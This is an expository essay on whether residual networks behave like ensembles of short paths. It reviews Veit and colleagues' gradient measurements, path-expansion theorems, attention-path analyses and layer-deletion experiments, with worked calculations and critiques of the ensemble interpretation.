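# Residual networks as ensembles of short paths, and whether gradient descent favours shallow computation

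## What is a residual network, and in what sense does it contain many paths?

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds its result to a running total, whereas a layer in an ordinary network replaces the previous layer's result with its own. Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun introduced the design in 2015 for image recognition. It made it possible to train networks of up to 1,202 layers, far deeper than earlier ones. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, also uses a running total.

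Each layer of a residual network adds its output to a running total, so a signal can pass through the layer or go around it. A deep residual network therefore contains many paths of different lengths from input to output. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) reported that nearly all of the gradient during training comes through the short paths. If this is right, a network with hundreds of layers may in some sense train as a shallow one, and training may favour solutions that need few sequential steps. How much of this follows depends on what a path is mathematically, which differs between the forward and backward passes.

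### Layers, gradients and the trouble with depth

A layer takes a list of numbers (a vector of activations), multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The most common such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Write f₁ for the whole operation of layer 1, f₂ for that of layer 2, and y₀ for the input. A plain three-layer network then computes

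y₃ = f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))).

Training uses a loss, a single number that grows as the network's output gets further from the right answer. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to every weight. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, using one batch of examples at a time. Backpropagation computes the gradient by running the network forward, storing the activations, and then applying the chain rule one layer at a time from the loss back to the input.

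At each layer, the chain rule multiplies by that layer's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes per small change in each input. In a plain network of n layers, the gradient that reaches the input is therefore a single product, Jₙ × … × J₂ × J₁. Boughammoura (2026), in *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System*, writes the backward pass as one system of linear equations and shows that each layer of a plain network receives its gradient along exactly one path.

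A gradient that is a single long product can easily become too small or too large. If each of 50 layers multiplies the gradient by 0.8, only about 0.00001 of it remains at the end, and the early layers hardly train. If each layer multiplies it by 1.2, it grows about 9,000-fold and the training steps become far too large. These are the vanishing and exploding gradient problems.

### The residual block

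He and colleagues changed the layer to

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁).

This unit is a residual block. The function fᵢ is its residual branch, and the unchanged yᵢ₋₁ is its skip connection. In the image networks that Veit and colleagues studied, each branch has two rounds of batch normalisation (which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread), ReLU and convolution (which slides one small filter across the whole image). Each block therefore has two convolutional layers, and their 110-layer network has 54 blocks.

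The Jacobian of a block is I + Jᵢ, where Jᵢ is now the Jacobian of the branch alone and I is the identity matrix. Because I leaves a vector unchanged, the gradient still passes through the block however small Jᵢ becomes.

A transformer fits the same formula. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an encoder that turns text into vectors, a stack of residual blocks, and a decoder that turns the final vector into scores for the next word. The branches are attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and small feed-forward networks. People who study how language models work internally call the running sum the residual stream, a term Chen and colleagues credit to Elhage and others (2021).

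### The unraveled view

Take three blocks and substitute each definition into the next, as Veit and colleagues did:

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

= [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

= [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

They drew the last line as a branching diagram and named it the unraveled view. In the diagram, data reach the output along many paths. At each block, a path either goes through the residual branch or takes the skip connection. A string of n zeros and ones labels each path through n blocks, so there are 2ⁿ paths. A network with 54 blocks has about 18 quadrillion.

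The length of a path is the number of residual branches it goes through. Three blocks give one path of length 0, three of length 1, three of length 2 and one of length 3. In general, n blocks give n!/(k!(n−k)!) paths of length k, the number of ways to pick k blocks out of n. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. For 54 blocks the mean length is 27 and the standard deviation is about 3.7, and Veit and colleagues report that more than 95% of the paths have lengths from 19 to 35. Only one path goes through all 54 branches, and only 54 paths go through exactly one.

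The paths in a residual network differ in length, which distinguishes it from a plain network. Having many paths is not unique to residual networks, since Veit and colleagues point out that a plain network also splits into many paths if one follows individual neurons instead of layers. The distribution of path lengths gives only the number of paths of each length. The amount of gradient each path carries has to be measured, and it varies greatly between paths.

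### Why the output is not a sum over paths

The network's output is the sum of the outputs of 2ⁿ separate paths, as the diagram suggests, only if every branch is linear, meaning that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). The last line of the expansion applies f₃ to a sum, and if f₃ is nonlinear, this is not the same as applying f₃ to each term and adding the results.

An example with two residual blocks shows that a network's output can differ from the sum of its paths computed separately. Suppose the activations are single numbers, both branches square their input, and the input is 1. The first block outputs 1 + 1 = 2 and the second outputs 2 + 4 = 6. Computed separately, the skip path gives 1, the path through f₁ alone gives 1, the path through f₂ alone gives 1, and the path through both gives f₂(f₁(1)) = 1, for a total of 4. The missing 2 is the cross term that appears when the second block squares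 the sum 1 + 1.

In the anonymous reviews that NIPS (now NeurIPS) published with *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Reviewer 4 objected that the unraveled view is mathematically accurate only for linear branches, and that otherwise the number of paths grows in proportion to depth rather than exponentially. Reviewer 1 counted at most four terms in the three-block formula: y₀ and the outputs of f₁, f₂ and f₃. Chen and colleagues write the general case the same way, as the input plus one term per block. These terms are not all shallow, because the last one, fₙ(yₙ₋₁), contains the computation of every earlier block.

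Reviewer 6 raised another objection, which applies even in the linear case. The product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + xₙ) expands to 2ⁿ terms, yet nobody would call it exponentially more complex than x₁x₂…xₙ. The reviewer granted that the analogy is imperfect, but I find it hard to dismiss as a warning against measuring complexity by the number of paths.

The objection is weaker for ReLU networks, but it still applies. For any one input, each ReLU is either on (it passes its number through) or off (it outputs zero). With those settings fixed, every branch is linear apart from constant offsets, so the sum over paths is exact for that input. In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove the related result that residual networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU have an exact first-order expansion. However, the settings depend on the full running sum that reaches each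 ReLU, so changing what one path contributes may switch other paths on or off.

### The Residual Expansion Theorem

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, offer a forward formula that does hold for nonlinear branches. They multiply every branch by a number λ, so that a block computes z + λFᵢ(z), and expand the stack of n blocks in powers of λ:

R(z) = z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher.

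Here z is the encoded input and Fⱼ′(z) is the Jacobian of branch j at z. The proof is by induction on the number of blocks. If X is the output of the first n−1 blocks, the last block returns X + λFₙ(X). Since X differs from z by λ Σ Fᵢ(z) plus smaller terms, a Taylor expansion of Fₙ around z gives λFₙ(X) as λFₙ(z) + λ² Σ Fₙ′(z)Fᵢ(z) plus smaller terms. Adding this to X gives the formula for n blocks.

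The terms in λ are n small models, each with one residual branch. Each term in λ² combines two branches by applying the linear approximation of Fⱼ at z to the output of Fᵢ, which Dherin and Munn stress is different from chaining them as Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)). In the squaring example the expansion is 1 + 2λ + 2λ² + λ³, which gives the correct output of 6 when λ = 1. The coefficient of λ² is F₂′(1)F₁(1) = 2, whereas chaining the branches would give F₂(F₁(1)) = 1.

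The theorem partly answers Reviewer 4, because a nonlinear residual network does have a forward expansion whose leading terms use one branch, then two. But the powers of λ in this expansion do not match path lengths. In the example, the longest path has length 2, yet the curvature of F₂ produces a λ³ term. Dherin and Munn therefore give the binomial coefficient only as a lower bound on the number of terms at each order.

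The formula is also a series in the branch scale λ, which is 1 in an ordinary residual network. The early terms dominate only if the branches are small relative to the running sum, which depends on initialisation and training. Taylor series also require smooth functions, and ReLU has a kink at zero. The theorem assumes that the decoder is linear up to a constant, but a language model usually normalises its final vector before computing the scores.

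Dherin and Munn write that their formula "verifies this ensemble perspective", which overstates the result if an ensemble means a set of separately trained models. As Dherin and Munn acknowledge, the paths share parameters, because the same branch Fᵢ appears in many terms. Experiments are needed to determine whether the paths still behave like an ensemble.

### Jets and switches

Chen and colleagues' jet expansions are a related decomposition, designed for analysing language models. A jet is a Taylor polynomial cut off at a chosen order and treated as a function. Chen and colleagues expand each block around the separate signals that feed into it and combine the results with weights that sum to one, whereas Dherin and Munn expand every branch around the encoded input. Applying the method through L blocks gives 2ᴸ explicit input-to-output functions plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for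 linear networks, but in general it does not vanish even at high order. Chen and colleagues describe the method as a way to rewrite a computation, not to approximate it.

In their experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, expansions came close to the real outputs, with an average cosine similarity near 1 (the value for two vectors that point in the same direction). But those expansions had one term per block, and each term started from an activation that all the preceding blocks had computed, so the experiments did not test the full sum over 2ᴸ paths.

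*Do ResNets Route?* (2026) attaches a gate to each residual branch and studies the output as a function of which branches are on, rather than as a sum of path outputs. Any function of n on-off switches can be written exactly as a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for each subset of switches. In the squaring example, the output is 1 with both branches off, 2 with either one on, and 6 with both on, so the terms are 1, 1, 1 and an interaction of 3. The forward pass therefore does have an exact sum of 2ⁿ terms, but they measure how branches act together, not signals that travelled along individual paths.

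### Why the gradient is a sum over paths

Going backward, the unraveled view needs no linear branches. Backpropagation multiplies Jacobians, and matrices obey the distributive law whatever functions they came from. For three blocks,

(I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂ + J₃J₂J₁.

Each of the eight terms corresponds to one path, and the number of Jacobians in the term is the path's length. Reviewer 1 also noticed this and suggested that it might be what Veit and colleagues had in mind. Boughammoura proves more generally that, in networks with skip connections, the gradient at a layer can be found by multiplying the Jacobians along each path from the output back to that layer, then summing the products. The proof assumes differentiable functions, and ReLU is differentiable everywhere except at zero.

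In a network of n blocks, the gradient reaches the weights of block i through the blocks above it, along 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ paths. In a 54-block network, it reaches the weights of block 50 along 16 paths and those of the last block along one.

Defining paths by this product also determines how many there are. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, put two parallel branches in each block and counted four ways through it, including one that uses both. But the Jacobian of such a block is I + J + J′, where J and J′ are the Jacobians of the two branches. It has three terms, so n blocks have 3ⁿ gradient paths, not 4ⁿ.

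Every Jacobian in the sum depends on the input to its block. For block i that input is yᵢ₋₁, the running sum built up by all the earlier blocks, including those the path skips. In the squaring example the derivative of the output is (1 + 4)(1 + 2) = 15, which splits into paths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The path through the second branch alone contributes 4, because that branch receives the value 2. If we delete the first block, the second branch receives 1 and its derivative drops to 2. The length-one path in the full network therefore has a different gradient from the one-block network that remains after deletion.

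Veit and colleagues measured path gradients this way. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole network, then, in the backward pass, chose k blocks and sent the gradient through the branches of those blocks and the skip connections of all the others. In their 54-block network, the path that goes through the branch of block 54 alone has length one, but its Jacobian depends on the output of the 53 blocks below it. A gradient can therefore travel a short path and still adjust a computation that is many blocks deep.

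## Which paths carry the gradient?

The gradient that reaches the input of a 54-block residual network is a sum of 2⁵⁴ terms, one for each path. Veit and colleagues measured the size of those terms in their 110-layer network, which they had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories.

### The measurement

In each backward pass, Veit et al. picked k blocks at random and sent the gradient through the residual branches of those blocks and the skip connections of the rest, so that it followed a single path of length k. They recorded the norm (length) of the gradient vector that reached the input. For each k, they took 1,000 measurements on random batches of training images.

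Each extra branch on a path multiplied the average gradient norm by a roughly constant factor below one, so a single short path carries far more gradient than a single long one. But there are also far fewer short paths, so Veit and colleagues multiplied the average norm at each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the resulting total came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, or 10 to 34 convolutional layers, which they call the effective paths. Paths through more than about 20 branches contributed almost nothing, although the average path goes through 27.

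The effective paths are only 0.45% of all paths. This percentage is less striking than it sounds, because in any network with 54 blocks, only 0.45% of the paths have a length of 17 or less. The experimental finding is that this small group carries nearly all the gradient.

### A model with one number

A simple model reproduces the band from 5 to 17. Suppose every residual branch multiplies the size of the gradient by the same factor β, the module gain, relative to skipping the branch. A path of length k then carries a gradient of size βᵏ. There are C(n,k) paths of length k through n blocks, so their total weight is C(n,k)βᵏ.

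The weights for all lengths add up to (1 + β)ⁿ. Dividing by this total gives a binomial distribution, as if each path went through each branch with probability β/(1 + β), so the mean length is nβ/(1 + β). Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, derived almost the same weights by comparing residual networks to spin glasses, which are physicists' models of disordered magnets. They also proved that in very deep networks nearly all the weight lies in a narrow band around β/(1 + β) of the depth. Their derivation assumes that each ReLU switches on or off at random, independently of the others, which is not true of real networks.

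With n = 54 and β = 0.26, the probability is 0.206, and path length has a mean of 11.1 and a standard deviation of 3.0. Two standard deviations either side of the mean gives a range of 5 to 17, which contains 97% of the weight and matches the range Veit and colleagues reported. This is our calculation. They did not publish a value for β, so we chose 0.26 to fit their range.

The effective paths are short in this model because β is small. If β were 1, the band would centre on length 27, where most of the paths are, and if β were 0.5, it would centre on 18. Training can change β, and Littwin and Wolf argue that β usually increases.

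### Do the path gradients point the same way?

Multiplying the number of paths by the average norm of their gradients gives the norm of the total gradient only if all the path gradients point in the same direction. Two vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 2 if they are aligned, 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposed. If N vectors of length m have unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about m√N, much less than mN when N is large.

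The table shows how much this matters when β = 0.26, n = 54, and the gradient at the output has size 1.

| Path length | Number of paths | Gradient along one path | Sum if all paths align | Sum if directions are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 54 | 0.26 | 14 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 24,804 | 0.018 | 436 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 0.0012 | 3,760 | 2.1 |
| 11 | 96 billion | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 35,100 | 0.11 |
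| 17 | 47 trillion | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5,350 | 0.0008 |
| 27 | 1.9 quadrillion | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.3 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

If the directions are unrelated, the squares of the norms add, and paths of length k have a total weight of C(n,k)β²ᵏ. This is again a binomial, with mean nβ²/(1 + β²), or 3.4 branches. The same measured norms are therefore consistent with an effective path length of about 11 branches or about 3.

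The two assumptions also imply very different sizes for the whole gradient. If the gradients along all the paths align, the whole gradient grows by a factor of 1.26⁵⁴, or about 263,000, between the output and the input. Such an exploding gradient is hard to reconcile with a network that trains well. If the path gradients have unrelated directions, the whole gradient grows about sixfold. Comparing its norm with the norms along single paths would help to distinguish the two assumptions, but Veit and colleagues did not report this comparison.

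Completely unrelated gradient directions are also a special case, because there are so many paths that even slight alignment changes the sum. If the gradients from pairs of paths of length 11 had an average cosine similarity of one in a million, the sum over the 96 billion such paths would be about 300 times larger than if they were unrelated. If the similarity were the same at every length, the peak would move back to 11. So which path lengths contribute most depends on a degree of alignment too small to see by comparing a few paths.

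Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, provide some evidence on alignment. They computed the Jacobian of each residual branch in trained image classifiers, mostly with 16 blocks, and took its singular value decomposition, which finds the input directions that a matrix stretches most, the output directions it sends them to, and the stretch factors (singular values). The top directions were nearly the same in every block, and each block's top input directions matched its top output directions. A gradient along these shared directions keeps its direction through every branch, so its path gradients add up as Veit and colleagues' multiplication assumes.

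The alignment was absent at initialisation and appeared during training, but only in networks with skip connections. However, Li and Papyan trained their convolutional networks with a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.1 and note that large weight decay strengthens the effect, whereas Abdi and Nahavandi used 0.0001 for their CIFAR-10 networks. The shared directions were also few, at most one per category in the fully connected networks, and the finding does not cover the rest of the gradient.

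Li and Papyan also found that the gains differ between blocks. In one network the largest singular value of block i was close to 1/i, at least in the later blocks. If a 54-block network followed this pattern throughout and its paths were fully aligned, the gradient would grow by a factor of (1 + 1)(1 + 1/2)…(1 + 1/54) = 55, so it would not explode. Weighted by gradient, a path would go through the branch of block i with probability 1/(i + 1), so the average path would go through 3.6 branches. The exact figure means little because it extrapolates from 16 blocks to 54, but the calculation shows that aligned paths can be much shorter than 11 branches.

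The evidence is stronger for the claim that short paths dominate than for the numbers 5 and 17. Most plausible corrections to these numbers would make the effective paths shorter. The claim would fail if the gradients of short paths mostly cancelled each other while those of long paths did not, but I see no reason to expect that.

### The gradient at the input and the gradient at the weights

Veit and colleagues measured the gradient at the network's input, but gradient descent changes the weights in all 54 blocks. Each block's weights get their gradient only through the blocks above it. In the model with β = 0.26 and aligned paths, the gradient passes through an average of 10.9 branches before reaching block 1, 5.6 before block 27 and none before block 54. The average over all blocks is 5.5, about half the average at the input.

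This makes the gradient paths of a typical weight even shorter than the headline number. It also means that vanishing gradients don't explain all of the shortness. For example, the last block has only one path, of length zero, whatever the value of β.

Veit and colleagues write about gradient "during training", but they measured a network that had finished training. In the published reviews of their paper, Reviewer 4 pointed out that a layer can have a low gradient because its filters are already trained, and asked for a plot of gradient sizes over the course of training. This objection is weaker for a comparison between path lengths, because every path starts from the same gradient at the output, so a small loss shrinks the gradient on all paths by the same factor. But the measurement does not rule out that the gains were different earlier in training, when most of the learning happened.

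### Training with short paths only

In a second experiment, which does bear on training, Veit and colleagues trained a 54-block network from scratch. For each batch of images, they trained only 23 randomly chosen blocks, bypassing the other 31 through their skip connections. Path lengths in a 23-block network centre on 11.5, so the trained paths roughly matched the effective paths in length. The resulting network had an error rate of 5.96%, against 6.10% for a network trained in full, a difference that was not statistically significant.

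The result shows that a 54-block network can learn CIFAR-10 to the same accuracy without receiving gradient along paths of more than 23 branches. The restriction was probably tighter than intended. Veit and colleagues matched the number of paths of each length in the 23-block network to the amount of gradient at each length in the full one, but within the smaller network short paths again carry most of the gradient. If β stayed at 0.26, the gradient-weighted average path length would be 4.7 branches instead of 11.5. Either β rose during this training or paths even shorter than intended were enough.

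Each block took part in about 43% of the batches, so all 54 blocks learned, and all 54 process every image at test time. The experiment therefore does not show that the trained network is shallow. It also does not show that ordinary training ignores the long paths, because two training methods can reach the same error rate with networks that compute different things.

An 11-block network also performs worse than a 54-block network whose effective paths go through 11 branches. Abdi and Nahavandi trained ordinary residual networks of several depths on CIFAR-10, five runs each. The median error was 7.75% with 11 blocks, 6.27% with 33 and 6.02% with 54. The 11-block network had about a sixth of the parameters of the 54-block one, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

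Abdi and Nahavandi tested networks with fewer blocks and several parallel branches in each, keeping the total at 1.7 million parameters. A network of 14 blocks with four branches each had a median error of 5.89% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the 54-block network. Six blocks with ten branches each gave 6.42%, close to published results for 54 ordinary blocks (6.37% and 6.61%). Three blocks with 23 branches each gave 7.37%. These results suggest that a network needs perhaps six to fourteen blocks in sequence on CIFAR-10, and that beyond this, extra parameters help about as much in parallel branches as in more blocks. The range depends on the task, and a harder one may need more blocks in sequence.

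### Does the band move as networks get deeper?

Abdi and Nahavandi hypothesised that the range of effective path lengths does not grow in proportion to depth. They reasoned that the gradient shrinks exponentially along a path, so the range must shift toward shallower paths as blocks are added. The one-number model does not support this reasoning. With β fixed at 0.26, doubling the network to 108 blocks doubles the mean length from 11 to 22, so the centre of the band stays at the same fraction of the depth. The band becomes 14 to 31, somewhat narrower than the 10 to 34 that strict proportion would give.

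Effective paths lengthen in proportion to depth unless each branch has a smaller gain in a deeper network. Some designs reduce the gain deliberately. Dherin and Munn trained residual networks without normalisation layers by shrinking the branch scale λ, and with λ = 1/n, networks with thousands of layers trained stably. In the model with aligned paths, gains proportional to 1/n give a mean path length that hardly changes with depth. If the gain is exactly 1/n, the mean stays just under one branch, however many blocks the network has.

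Dherin and Munn got better test accuracy with λ closer to 1/√n. A gain of 1/√n gives a mean path length of about 9 branches for 100 blocks and 99 for 10,000, so the mean length grows with depth, but more slowly. The better-performing setting gave more weight to long paths, which is some evidence that long paths are useful. But a larger λ also strengthens every branch, including those on short paths, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

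### Paths through attention layers

Transformers need a slightly different definition of a path. In an attention layer, each head takes a weighted average of the vectors at different positions in the text and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. The weights are called the attention pattern. A layer usually has several heads in parallel. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, define a path by choosing either one head or the skip connection at each layer.

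Dong and colleagues show that the output of a network made only of attention layers and skip connections is exactly the sum of its paths' contributions, apart from a constant term. Each path multiplies the input by the attention patterns and matrices of the heads it goes through. Unlike the unraveled view of an image network, this sum holds in the forward direction, because an attention layer is linear once its patterns are fixed. But like ReLU settings, the patterns depend on everything that earlier layers have added to the running sum. The result also leaves out the feed-forward networks that real transformers have between their attention layers.

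Dong and colleagues then prove that long paths lose information. Repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more alike, and the attention patterns become more uniform as this happens. For a path without skip connections, and with small enough weights, the difference between positions roughly cubes at each layer. Leaving constants aside, a difference of 0.1 would fall to 0.001 after one layer and to 0.000000001 after two. They also removed the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, and the vectors at different positions quickly became nearly identical. They caution that removing the connections gives the feed-forward networks inputs unlike those they were trained on.

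To test which paths matter in a trained model, Dong and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks:

- memorising random labels for the words of 500 sentences
- sorting eight letters into alphabetical order
- deciding which of ten points lie on the convex hull (the outer boundary) of the set

The researchers trained models with six layers and two or three heads per layer in the ordinary way. They then sampled paths of one length, added up the outputs of only those paths and measured the accuracy. Paths of length one reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. The path of length zero, which skips every layer, carried no useful information. The researchers concluded that a transformer "relies almost exclusively on short paths".

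This claim is stronger than the experiment supports. Like Veit and colleagues' falling curve, the experiment measures the strength of typical paths at each length, but it doesn't multiply that strength by the number of paths. A network with six layers and two heads per layer has 12 paths of length one and 240 of length four, so many weak long paths might together contribute as much as a few strong short ones. A long path that corrects the mistakes of short ones would also look useless when tested alone.

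A path of length one through layer 6 uses an attention pattern that layer 6 computed from the output of the five layers before it, so the path's accuracy could depend on six layers of computation. The same difficulty arises in image networks, where the Jacobian on a short path depends on every block below it.

With more heads, a larger share of paths is long, because each head adds a path through the layer while only one path skips it. With H heads per layer, the average path goes through H/(H + 1) of the layers, or four layers out of six with two heads. Dong and colleagues plotted these counts for several well-known models and found that GPT-3's paths were the most heavily concentrated at long lengths. They suggested that this might be why other researchers matched its performance on some tasks with far smaller models. But the counts don't measure how much each path contributes, and in image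 networks, paths of the most common lengths carry almost no gradient.

### Language models

Later work on language models has used paths without measuring how much gradient each length carries. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), citing Veit and colleagues, presents a model's prediction as a combination of shallow networks. To help interpret the model, it distinguishes a direct path from the input word to the output scores, paths through one attention head, and paths in which one head processes another's output.

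*Context Staircase* (2026) comes closer to measuring training. It splits the gradient that reaches a transformer's word embeddings (the input vectors that represent words) into a direct path, attention paths and feed-forward paths. It uses this split to form hypotheses about how the embeddings develop, then checks them on a real language-model training run. But it groups the paths by layer type, so an attention path may be short or long.

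The closest work on direction is *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024), which extends Li and Papyan's method to large language models. It computes the Jacobian of each transformer block without the skip connection and measures how closely the top singular vectors align from layer to layer. Combining these alignments with each block's gain would estimate effective path length in a language model. There seems to be no such published estimate, so the best direct measurement of gradient by path length is still the one Veit and colleagues made on a CIFAR-10 classifier in 2016.

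## What does deleting or reordering layers show?

The size of the gradient along a path shows how strongly training acts on that path, but not which parts of the finished network matter when it classifies an image. To test which parts matter, Veit and colleagues took trained networks and, in separate experiments, deleted one block, deleted many blocks and shuffled the order of the blocks, measuring the error without retraining. They concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on each other and that together they behave like an ensemble.

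They used their 54-block CIFAR-10 network and a 200-layer, 66-block network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Both networks were trained normally, with nothing to prepare them for missing blocks.

### Deleting one block

To delete block i, Veit and colleagues replaced yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) with yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁, so the next block received the running sum unchanged. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, a plain convolutional network with no skip connections. They gave all its layers the same number of channels so that they could remove any one.

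Deleting any single layer of the VGG network raised its error to 90%, which is chance level with ten categories. Deleting a block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few downsampling blocks, which shrink the feature maps. Deleting one of those raised the error modestly. The ImageNet network behaved similarly, but its downsampling blocks mattered more.

Veit and colleagues explain the contrast by counting paths. Deleting any one block leaves half of the 2⁵⁴ paths intact, while the VGG network has only one path, which any deletion breaks. But the networks also differ in what a layer does to its input. A plain layer replaces its input, so deleting one gives the next layer a kind of vector it never received in training. A residual block only adds to its input, so deleting one leaves the next block's input close to what it was in training. The comparison shows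 that skip connections let a network keep working after a deletion, but not that the number of paths is the reason.

The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, had already done a similar experiment on highway networks, an earlier design in which learned gates control how much of each layer's output replaces its input. They closed the gates of one layer at a time in 50-layer networks, so that the layer copied its input. In a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), closing any one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect. In a network trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), closing any one of the first 40 or so layers noticeably hurt performance.

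### Deleting many blocks

Veit and colleagues then deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once from the 54-block network. The error rose smoothly with the number of deletions, reaching about 20% after 10 deletions, and performance dropped severely after 20 deletions. An intact network of this kind has an error of about 6%, so 10 deletions roughly tripled the error, though Veit and colleagues call the drop in performance up to that point slight.

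They argue that deletion mostly removes long paths. A path survives only if none of its branches is among the deleted ones. Of the C(n,x) paths of length x, C(n−d,x) use only the blocks that remain after d deletions, so the surviving fraction is

C(n−d, x) / C(n, x).

With 54 blocks and 10 deletions, the fraction of paths of length 11 that survive is C(44,11)/C(54,11) = (44/54) × (43/53) × … × (34/44), or about 8%. The table gives the fraction for other cases.

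| Path length | After 1 deletion | After 10 deletions | After 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |

Veit and colleagues write that many of the effective paths, those of length 5 to 17, remain valid after 10 deletions. The number that survive is large, but at most of these lengths it is a small share of the original paths. The formula also counts a surviving path as unchanged, although its branches now receive a different running sum. The fraction of surviving paths is therefore a weak guide to how much of the original computation remains.

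### Changing the order

In the third experiment, Veit and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks with matching dimensions and left the downsampling blocks in place. They measured the disorder with the Kendall tau coefficient, which is 1 when the order is unchanged and falls as more pairs of blocks end up in reverse order. The error again rose smoothly with the disorder.

This is surprising, because a shuffled network contains paths that did not exist during training. But blocks were swapped only within a stage (a run of blocks between two downsampling steps), because their dimensions match only there. The 54-block network has three stages of 18 blocks, so a block that works on fine detail in the first stage never changed places with one from the third.

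### What would make it an ensemble?

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually trained separately, by averaging them or taking a vote. Combining them helps when the models make different mistakes. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

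Adding members to an ensemble improves it smoothly, with diminishing gains. Veit and colleagues tested whether a residual network's error also depends smoothly on the number of valid paths, which would indicate that the paths behave like an ensemble. They acknowledge that residual networks are not strict ensembles.

Several published reviews of the paper by Veit and colleagues objected to the inference that residual networks are ensembles. Reviewer 1 noted that the paper never defined "ensemble" and recommended the weaker claim that the networks "behave like" ensembles. An earlier version was titled *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, and Veit and colleagues thank the reviewers for suggesting the final title.

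Reviewer 5 pointed out that ordinary ensemble members train independently, whereas the paths share weights and train together. Two paths that both go through block 3 share that block's mistakes, so there is less reason to expect their errors to cancel. Reviewer 6 described an "echo chamber", an ensemble whose members all vote the same way. Deleting members of such an ensemble is harmless because the extra members never added anything, and the deletion experiments cannot rule this out.

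The result of the smoothness test also fits poorly with the number of paths. Deleting 10 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ paths, about 18 trillion, which is roughly a thousandth of the original 18 quadrillion. (Veit and colleagues put the factor at roughly a millionth, but 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.) An ordinary ensemble would lose little accuracy if it were randomly cut from 18 quadrillion members to 18 trillion, because extra members stop helping at far smaller sizes, but here the error tripled. Although the cut is not random, since deletion removes long paths more often than short ones, the result is still hard to see as evidence for an ensemble that large. The error depends smoothly on the number of blocks, and the network has only 54.

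*Do ResNets Route?* tested the most literal version of the claim, that the network's output is an average over its subnetworks. It ran all 256 subnetworks formed by switching blocks on or off in ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet classifier with 8 blocks. The average of their outputs chose the same category as the full network for 0.6% of 10,000 images. For ResNet-34, which has 16 blocks and 65,536 subnetworks, agreement was 2.5%. These results rule out a plain average, but most of the subnetworks are missing about half their blocks, and Veit and colleagues did not claim that such damaged networks work well.

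The same experiment measured interactions, the joint effects of a group of blocks that remain after subtracting the effects of all smaller groups. The total squared interaction was largest for groups of 5 blocks out of 8 and 10 out of 16. Most of this pattern could come from the erratic outputs of badly damaged subnetworks, so it is weak evidence that blocks depend heavily on each other in the intact network. Each interaction among k blocks is a sum, with alternating signs, of the outputs of 2ᵏ subnetworks. If those outputs were unrelated random numbers, the average group size, weighted by squared interaction, would be 5.3 for 8 blocks and 10.7 for 16, close to the measured averages of 5.0 and 9.9.

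### Small steps

Reviewer 6 suggested a simpler explanation for the robustness: each branch's output is small compared with the running sum, so removing one changes little. The reviewer reported checking this experimentally.

Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*, published measurements that support it. In 110-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the output of the residual branch was tiny relative to its input in every block except the first of each stage. (Why the outputs are so small is a question about initialisation and training, which the next section takes up.)

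Chang and colleagues treat a residual network as an approximation to a differential equation. In the equation, the activations change continuously over a fixed period, and each block of the network takes one step through that period. Deleting a block removes its branch's output from the running sum at that point. If that output is small, the next block's input barely changes.

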